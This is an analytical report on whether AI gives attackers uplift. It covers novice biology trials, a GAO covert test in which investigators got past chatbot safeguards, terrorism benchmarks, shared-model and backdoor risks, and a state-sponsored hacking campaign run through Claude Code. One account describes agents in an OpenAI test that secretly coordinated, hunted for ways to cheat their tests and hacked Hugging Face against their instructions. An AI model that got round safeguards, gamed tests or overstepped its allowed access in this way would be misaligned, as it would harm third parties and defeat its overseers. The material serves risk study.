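The trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the main measure, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. An effect on rarer successes would be even harder to detect. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a 1% success rate from a 2% one.

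In the chat logs, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer. Participants who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

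The trial was easier than a real project in that participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. It was harder in that they could not study after hours or ask anyone for help, and had only four hours of training in using AI.

The age of the models matters more, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, which is where their novices got stuck. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The upper limit of 2.6 applies to people with little training using mid-2025 models, so it isn't a limit on what the models of late 2026 can add.

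### Novices at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve medicine or weapons, and "in silico" means on a computer. Over two months, ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those working with AI could compare answers from several models.

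In a study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for novices with it. That is roughly three and a half times as high, though novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong. The study reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

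Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, because the questions were very hard. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts without AI 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, so some of the lead may reflect longer effort. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

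AI made much more difference in the computer study than in the laboratory trial, probably because the two studies counted success differently. The computer study gave credit for each right answer, whereas the laboratory trial's main measure required a run of successes, and the chance of completing such a run falls quickly as steps are added. The quality of the models can't be the main reason, since both studies used several of the same ones.

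Physical skill presumably matters too, since a novice with good advice can still contaminate a dish of cells. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the laboratory AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes practised manual skill. AI did not raise final success at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences, which can be done at a desk. Some participants in the computer study also had earlier experience of testing and prompting models, so they may have been better at getting answers from them.

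The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the laboratory trial was too small to rule out more than a doubling. The laboratory result is more relevant to a biological attack, because the attacker has to produce something physical. On-screen results matter more for attacks that take place entirely on computers, such as hacking, because a good answer can take effect without any physical work.

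### Tests of dangerous answers

Trials with people are slow and expensive. Asking a model for dangerous help and having someone judge the answer is much quicker. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026. It published the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). Two of the platforms produced information for a bombing meant to kill many people. The other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms.

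*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, describes how the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers who knew little about AI. Ready-made prompts from earlier research failed on all four platforms, so the investigators improvised and eventually got past the safeguards. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours if a platform gave them nothing feasible, but each one produced a plan in under 12.

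GAO called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out with the information provided, which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed. Investigators visited suggested locations, looked for the materials, and consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist. The experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Brinsa notes that GAO built no device and could not verify every step.

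GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information "wasn't new", but estimates that the platforms reduced weeks or months of work to hours. This estimate is a judgement, because GAO did not have a second team plan the same attacks without AI. The testers were also professional investigators, and a real novice might have given up after the first refusals. Investigators tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out, so the results can show that the safeguards sometimes fail but not how often.

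The companies told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. That failure rate, below 1%, is the wrong measure of how much the responses could help an attacker, who can discard 322 useless answers and keep three useful ones. Answers that look harmless one at a time may also together form part of a plan.

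Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, published a benchmark in July in which 27 models answered almost 2,500 prompts drawn from real terrorist uses (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, 2026). Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up. The benchmark's director explains in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* that it compares how readily each model helps and how much that help would add to an operation. Around a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

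How often models refused depended a good deal on what the testers asked and how. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning several other kinds of weapon. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused fully in 57% of all responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

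The average across 27 models is also an odd measure, because an attacker can choose the most helpful model. Two of the 27 were open-weight models without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, those two could account for up to 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points.

The comparison with web search makes the benchmark more informative about uplift than a count of refusals would be, but it only scores answers. Nobody tried to carry out a task with a search engine or a model. Tech Against Terrorism calls its result a conservative floor because it used only single questions in English and covered 26 of 151 use cases. That is fair as a description of what a determined user could get the models to write. The result may not be a floor for uplift, though, because some answers that graders considered usable might not help the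 people who received them.

A dangerous answer can be accurate and detailed but add nothing to an attacker's abilities, because the attacker would have found the same information anyway, cannot follow it, or gets stuck at a later step. Hong and colleagues' trial best illustrates this. Participants given unfiltered models for eight weeks had far more help than any single answer could give, but no more of them finished than in the control group. A trial with people accounts for all three problems, and its control group shows what participants would have managed without AI.

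Trials also have weaknesses. Paid volunteers lack a terrorist's motivation, and newer models were available by the time Hong and colleagues published their results, about six months after the last session. Testers can examine a new model's answers soon after its release, so such tests are useful for checking safeguards and deciding which abilities most need a trial. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That agrees with GAO's experience and is a reason to take seriously what the models could add without safeguards.

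### Whether AI adds anything to public information

If everything in GAO's plans was already public, a sceptic can reasonably ask what the AI contributed. California's AI safety law partly supports this objection, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly available information.

The objection that AI adds little to an attacker's abilities is strong where attackers never lacked information. Libraries and the web have held a great deal of dangerous knowledge for decades, yet attacks that kill very large numbers of people have remained rare. Perhaps attackers mostly lack materials, nerve or practical skill. If so, an AI that repackages text helps with steps that were already easy, and the hard step still limits what attackers can do.

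In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) argues, by contrast, that a lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, because planning and carrying out an attack requires expertise and wanting to do great harm does not. This is a reason to worry about anything that supplies expertise. But capability also includes money, equipment and manual skill, so even if Klempner is right about the past, AI may relieve only part of the shortage.

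The main reply to the objection is that having access to information is different from being able to use it. Someone has to find the relevant pieces among thousands of irrelevant or mistaken ones and put them in order. In one of Zhang and colleagues' eight tests, a long virology exercise, every participant received the scientific paper that contained the key method. AI gave no advantage there, with an average score of 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because participants had the paper, they only had to read it and didn't have to search for the method. If so, a good part of AI's help in the other tests may have been finding the right source. The evidence is only suggestive, because the instructions for the virology test accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to answer.

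Correcting mistakes may help even more. Unlike a textbook, AI can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, which used software to classify the responses, the share that involved correcting a major error was 37 percentage points higher with AI, though the 95% interval is very wide, from 6 to 67 points. Independent explanation and independent research did not change significantly. Participants seem not to have noticed the help with errors, as only 12% rated error detection the most useful kind of help.

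Models also make errors, such as the wrong DNA sequences in the laboratory trial, and users may not notice them. When novices using AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. An attacker this overconfident could waste months or be injured.

AI can also save time, and a plotter who takes too long may be caught. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of being discovered each week. The chance of staying undetected is about 36% over 20 weeks and 90% over two. An AI that only cut the preparation time from 20 weeks to two would make the plotter about two and a half times as likely to finish preparing undetected. The benefit is smaller if most of the risk comes from buying materials, which takes as long as before.

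By saving effort, AI may also increase the number of people who attempt an attack. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of the AI group started the tasks. Outside a trial, where people aren't paid to take part, many would presumably give up while working out where to begin. A study that assigns everyone the same project will understate the effect of helping people past that stage.

The objection limits what GAO's result can prove about catastrophes, but it doesn't show that uplift is zero. People made bombs long before chatbots existed, so *p*₀ for a bombing is well above zero and AI cannot multiply it without limit. AI can still save an attacker effort, but the harm from a bombing is usually local. For an engineered epidemic, *p*₀ is tiny, so the ratio could be enormous. But the evidence that AI gets novices all the way to a finished product is weakest for epidemics, at least for the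 models of mid-2025.

Using a hosted model also carries a risk for the attacker that reading a library book does not, because the provider may keep the conversation and act on it. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's covert account after the testing ended. This was too late to stop the plan but might have been early enough to alert the police to a real plotter. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids that risk.

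## One AI system working across many services

Uplift concerns one person's attempt at one attack. The fourth premise of the argument for worry is about reach: copies of an AI, and its use in many services, could multiply whatever an attacker is able to do. "Across many services" can mean four different things:

- One model underlies many products.
- One agent holds permissions in many accounts.
- One attacker divides a task among several providers.
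- Many copies of a model work together.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, buying from several providers limits the damage from a flaw in one model but gives an attacker more models to choose from.

### Four ways to gain reach

A hospital's record system, a bank's payment checks and a law firm's research assistant may all send their requests to the same model. Someone who finds an input that makes the model misbehave in one of these products can try it in the others with a fair chance of success. Each product may add its own filters, so the input won't always work, but the attacker has to find it only once. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has studied how banks and other financial firms depend on AI suppliers, including how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated the supply is, and how easily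 a firm could switch suppliers. It found that regulators have too little data to monitor this dependence well. In a letter published in August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey warned of the cyber risk from leading AI models and called for resilience among critical outside suppliers (FSB, 2026).

An agent is useful partly because people give it access to email, files or a company's servers, or the authority to pay bills. Anyone who takes control of the agent, perhaps through a stolen password or a false instruction placed where the agent will read it, gains all of that access at once. Combined access can allow more harm than each kind would separately. For example, many firms prevent fraud by having one employee request a payment and another approve it, but this safeguard fails if the same agent does both jobs. The harm usually stays within one household or company, but it becomes large if agents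 at many companies have the same weakness, or if the company runs something like a power grid.

Dividing a task among providers works differently, because each provider sees only part of the task. Suppose a harmful project takes twelve requests and a provider could work out its purpose from any four of them. A single provider that received all twelve could identify the project, but four providers that each received three could not. The attacker must plan the division and combine the results, which takes skill that beginners lack, so this method better suits capable groups. A beginner can instead look for the least careful provider. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among leading models, so someone refused by one model may find another that helps.

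An attacker who can copy an AI agent doesn't need to recruit people. Finding and training twenty skilled hackers takes months, but anyone who can pay for the computing can start twenty copies of an agent in minutes. The copies can attack many targets at once, or divide up one job and share what they find. In an influence campaign, copies could pose as thousands of unrelated people and agree with one another to make an opinion look popular, though many accounts don't guarantee much effect on what people think.

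### Ten services and one flaw

Suppose ten services each run a different model, and each model independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, one service would fail. If all ten shared a single model with the same 10% chance, the average would still be one, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, but the chance of all ten failing together would rise from one in ten billion (0.1¹⁰) to one in ten.

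The shared model also raises the chance that no service fails, from 35% (0.9¹⁰) with ten models to 90% with one. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on how many services must fail to cause serious harm.

| Failures needed for serious harm | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| At least five | 0.16% | 10% |
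| All ten | One in ten billion | 10% |

The shared model is safer when one or two failures are enough to cause harm, and the separate models are safer when it takes three or more. Ten clinics that hold copies of the same patient files are safer with the shared model, because a thief needs to get into only one. Ten ambulance services that can cover for one another are safer with the separate models.

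The figure of one in ten billion assumes that the models fail independently. Suppose one percentage point of each model's 10% chance of failing comes from a flaw that all ten share, perhaps because their developers used some of the same training data. Then the chance that all ten fail together is at least 1%, which is 100 million times higher. The risk therefore depends heavily on how similar the available models are.

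### How different the available models are

Models from different companies have a lot in common. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents that use the same model can all fail on the same inputs, and even different models often share a basic design, training methods and large collections of web text. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) therefore counts linked failures of several models as a separate risk from the failure of one model that everyone uses.

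*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the same problem in financial trading. They separated each AI trader's actions into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. If *N* traders each have a remainder with variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two traders' remainders is *ρ*, then

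Variance of the average remainder = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. More capable models also deviated in more similar ways. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similarly they deviated, so a bank that buys from two companies may get less protection than it expects. But seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of sharing a company.

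In a simulated market, similarity among AI traders helped as long as the traders had accurate information. The more AI traders took part, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With this commentary, the pricing error grew with the share of AI traders, to between five and seven times the baseline. An attacker might therefore be able to influence many AI systems at once by corrupting something they all read, without tampering with the systems themselves. The test was severe because all eight comments in every round agreed, whereas real traders see conflicting opinions.

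Testing each model's security separately can miss this kind of similarity. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for a whole group of models. They take the smallest number of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the group, and divide it by the number of models in the group. If one attack defeats 17 models out of 20, the score for 85% of the group is 1/20, or 0.05. If defeating 17 models takes 17 different attacks, the score is 0.85.

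In tests on programs that recognise handwritten digits, groups with more varied designs and training scored higher. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on the answers of a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of them fell substantially, although each program was about as easy to attack as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude model also scored lower than the groups they came from. The scores are estimates, and the method assumes an attacker who can see inside the models, which outsiders can't do with hosted models. Still, a customer who chooses three brands may be getting three models trained on the answers of the same teacher model.

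### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

Someone may also deliberately put a flaw into a shared model. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays inactive until a particular signal sets it off. A hidden loyalty is a concealed tendency to serve one party's interests. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies hidden loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. The narrowest kind is much like a simple backdoor, with one trigger and one fixed action. A model with the broadest kind would look for chances to help the party it serves in every conversation. Researchers have built narrow versions, but nobody has shown that current methods can produce the broad ones.

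The nearest public example is from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. The case shows how one person's views could influence the answers of a widely used product without any announcement.

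*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) considers governments the most likely to plant such behaviour, since they have money, patience and a record of sabotage. Employees are moderately likely to do so, and the report singles out senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups might try, but would probably succeed less often. Ordinary criminals have little reason to try, because theft and extortion pay better. The main method is to corrupt a model's training data. Outsiders can attempt this with public data but can't control whether the developer uses it or what the model learns from it, whereas an insider can be more precise.

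Once the developer releases a model with the planted behaviour in its weights, every product that other companies build on it carries the behaviour too, unless later training happens to remove it. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with an invented story set in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Foreign intelligence officers corrupt a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle weaknesses to American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software, and the officers use the weaknesses to get into all of them. The developer discovers the problem after nine months, but replacing the agent isn't enough, because the code it wrote is still running and nobody can tell which parts are safe.

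A lot has to go right for the attackers in this scenario. The corrupted data must get past the developer's filters, the model must learn the intended behaviour and no other, and the weaknesses must survive review by people and other programs. But each of these has to happen only once, and after that, reaching another thousand companies takes almost no extra effort.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence: securing the computers used to train and run models, keeping auditable records of training data, examining finished models, and monitoring deployed models so that harmful actions can be blocked even if their cause is unknown. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that developers should restrict access to training, even for executives, and that governments should buy models from several suppliers and get their testing tools from a separate source. Detection is still unreliable.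 *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have trained hidden loyalties into open-weight models, and that tests of the models' answers failed to find them.

There is also some reason for optimism. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that someone who corrupts one company's model probably hasn't corrupted its rivals' models too, so customers can have models from different companies check one another's work. The list of people or groups a model might plausibly be made to serve is short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names, so testers can check for loyalty to each. The essay acknowledges that cross-checking fails if one attacker gets into every leading company, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no rival can check its models, which the essay rates as more likely than not. Distillation might weaken the check too,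 since a rival's model trained on a corrupted model's outputs could pick up some of its behaviour. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that a company's leader could have each generation of models pass the loyalty to the next, until it reaches military systems that could carry out a coup.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

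Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, which passwords to use and what data to take. Copies of Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they found. The operators had disguised the work as legitimate security testing and split it into tasks that each seemed innocent.

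Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Even with one-hour runs and ten-minute reviews, one person who only reviewed results could keep six such operations going at once. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

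Critics disputed how much of this was new. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. The AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up and which ordinary tools could have done. That is a fair objection to the 80–90% figure, which measures the AI's share of the work rather than uplift. An ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of scanning. The estimate of ten people comes closer to measuring uplift, but it is the company's own judgement.

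Others complained that they couldn't check the account. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, points out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations find out whether they too had been victims. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, since they were likely to be caught, and suspected they wanted attention.

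Using a single provider led to the hackers' discovery. Their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company closed accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. If the hackers had spread the work over several companies' models, each company would have seen only part of it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some independent researchers doubted in late 2025 that agents could carry out many-step tasks without human help. Within a year, agents had broken into a real company without human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, and several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No human was misusing the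 agents. OpenAI had given them test tasks, and they organised the attack themselves, against their instructions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. A team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and while looking for ways to cheat, some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. In the end, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

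The agents quickly divided the work among themselves. One agent handed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, which sent out hundreds of assignments that other agents often divided further. Agents adopted code words for claiming a piece of work or telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would be useful to the rest. METR concludes that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even given a long time.

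The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about how the test was scored. On 10 July an agent found working passwords exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined. By that afternoon, less than three days after the first message, an agent could run its own programs there. By the following morning the group had reached private databases. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of those that METR counted as active on the message board at the time. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, whereas a conspiracy of 700 people would very probably include some who refused or told the police.

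The group also wasted most of its effort on defeating a check that OpenAI had not installed, and it never found the general method of cheating it was looking for. Agents duplicated work and sometimes got into conflicts. METR finds it hard to say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. METR also relied on AI tools to read most of the records, and it warns that these tools may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

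This is evidence of what a large group of agents could do for someone planning deliberate harm, but conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI supplied the computing power and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. An attacker would also need the agents to keep to the plan, and these agents abandoned theirs within hours. That would make such a group less useful to an attacker with a specific target, such as one power station, but not to one who would be satisfied with any widespread damage.

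### When one provider is safer than several

Dependence on a single provider has advantages. If ten products use one hosted model, the provider can repair a flaw in all of them with a single update. Suppose that update takes one day, while ten companies with separate models would each take 30 days to fix the same flaw. Sharing a model would then leave each product exposed for 29 fewer days. The provider can also notice that several customers are facing the same attack, which none of them could see alone.

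In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of one algorithm throughout a field on partly similar grounds. They write mainly about hiring, and argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when every decision comes from the same source. They also reject the common objection that a shared algorithm would shut more people out of work. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. That reply doesn't apply to security, because the number of failures isn't fixed, and an attack on a shared model can disable every service that uses it.

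Quick repair also helps only if the harm is slow. A provider that fixes a flaw within a day can stop most of a month-long fraud, but not an attack that shuts down every customer in an hour. The fix can't recover data that thieves have already copied, and it doesn't reach open-weight models on other people's computers. The update system is also a danger, because anyone who controls it can send a harmful change to every product at once.

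Diversity among AI systems is most useful where services can replace one another and an attacker would have to disable most of them. Hospitals in one region, for example, would benefit from not all depending on the same model, provided the alternatives fail in different ways. Diversity is least useful where attackers can choose their target. A terrorist seeking advice needs only one provider with poor safeguards, so each additional provider is another chance to succeed unless all of them meet a decent standard.

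Using two models instead of one can make a service more or less secure, depending on how its designers combine the models' decisions. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each model, independently. If a payment needs approval from both, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time. If approval from either is enough, the attacker succeeds 19% of the time. The more alike the models are, the closer both figures come to the 10% for a single model.

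## How terrorists and governments can get hold of advanced AI

The argument for worry also assumes that people who want mass harm or total domination will obtain advanced AI. The easiest way is to sign up for a hosted model. They could also download open weights, steal the weights of a closed model, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, get a system from a friendly government, or build one themselves. These routes differ widely in price and in how much control the original developer keeps.

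| Route | What the user gets | Main cost | Who can manage it | Can the provider watch or cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a hosted model | Use of a strong model, with safeguards | A subscription or a fee per use | Almost anyone | Yes |
| Open weights | A copy to run and alter, some months behind the best | Chips and engineers | Small groups on a small scale, states on a large one | No |
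| Theft | A copy of a leading model, perhaps an unreleased one | A skilled break-in or a corrupt employee, then chips | Mainly states | No |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | Many accounts, then training | AI companies and states | Only while the copying is going on |
| Supply by a friendly state | Whatever the supplier allows | Money or political favours | Allied governments and proxies | The supplier can, if it hosts the model |
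| Building from scratch | A model under the owner's full control | Hundreds of millions of dollars | A few states and large companies | There is no outside provider |

### Accounts and rented models

Anyone with an account can use strong models without buying hardware. Members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, have used ordinary accounts, and so did the US government investigators who got attack plans from four chatbots. But the provider may notice an attacker and intervene.

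Providers also withhold some abilities from ordinary customers. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), the US government ordered the company in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls. A foreign government that ran its police files through a model hosted by an American company could suddenly lose access, and the provider might see whom the police were looking for. A short hacking campaign is less vulnerable to losing access. The espionage group of 2025, for example, needed Claude only until it had the data it wanted.

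Some companies rent out open-weight models, which gives customers a form of access between having an account with the developer and downloading the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum and puts the critical boundary at the publication of weights. Once the weights are published, only the company renting out the model can monitor its customers, and some companies may not try. TechInformed reports that the licence of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires certain hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. But this condition doesn't apply to people who run the model only for themselves, and a terrorist would ignore it anyway.

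### What it takes to run downloaded weights

Weights, stolen or not, are useless without chips to run them, power for the chips, and people who can keep the system working. A thief may also have to write the software that runs them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, gives an idea of the scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes according to Forkast, or half a byte per weight. If the newer model is the same size, it fits on an ordinary hard disk. To run at a useful speed, however, the weights have to be in the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the number of chips needed just to hold the weights is

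1,400 / 288 ≈ 4.9

or five in practice. A standard server has eight, which leaves about 900 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

Suppose that one such server costs $500,000 to buy or $40 an hour to rent, draws 14 kilowatts and runs 50 agents at once. These are rough assumptions, and the number of agents could easily be several times higher or lower. A small group might want 50 agents, while a government might want 100,000 to read messages and reports from across a country.

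| | Small group | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | 50 | 100,000 |
| Servers | 1 | 2,000 |
| Chips | 8 | 16,000 |
| Cost to buy | $500,000 | $1 billion |
| Cost to rent for 30 days | $28,800 | $57.6 million |
| Power, before cooling | 14 kilowatts | 28 megawatts |
| Technical staff | A few engineers | Probably hundreds |

A well-funded terrorist group could afford the server, and a lone attacker might be able to rent one for a few days. The government's system would use about as much electricity as 23,000 American homes. Many states could afford the billion dollars, but export authorities would notice an order for 16,000 advanced chips.

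Computing limits governments more than terrorists, because watching a whole population takes a great deal of work every day, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on its simulated company networks cost about $42, as Martin reports. A month's rent for the small group's server would pay for almost 700 successful attacks. Real networks may be harder to attack, since nobody was defending the simulated ones, but the cost of computing alone would not stop a small group from trying.

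### How far open-weight models trail the best

Most recent estimates put open-weight models two to seven months behind the best publicly available hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay as the number of days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the delay was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no one had released a better open-weight model. A delay measured this way rises every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so a single figure can mislead. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026.

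Chinese companies account for much of this closeness. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

Most estimates for hacking are longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. A model that can carry out each technique may still fail to complete a long attack. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores used to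 estimate it come from only a few tests.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident.

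AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) has the latest hacking result. Both models tried to break into three new simulated networks. On the easiest, Kimi succeeded in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 only came close. Neither completed the hardest, which two newer OpenAI models had done. There were too few attempts to show which of the two is better. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released, and Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks.

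This delay determines how long the safeguards on a hosted model can contain a new danger. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes the first that can guide a novice through a laboratory step where novices used to fail. Its provider can add a filter within days or limit the model to vetted customers. If the delay for biology is the same as for hacking, a model with the same ability will become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August, and the provider's filter will have no effect on it. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. It may be long enough to fix a good deal of software, but it is much too short to replace a power grid's control equipment.

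Something close to this has already happened with hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Seven months later the public could download a model that kept up with Mythos 5. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin.

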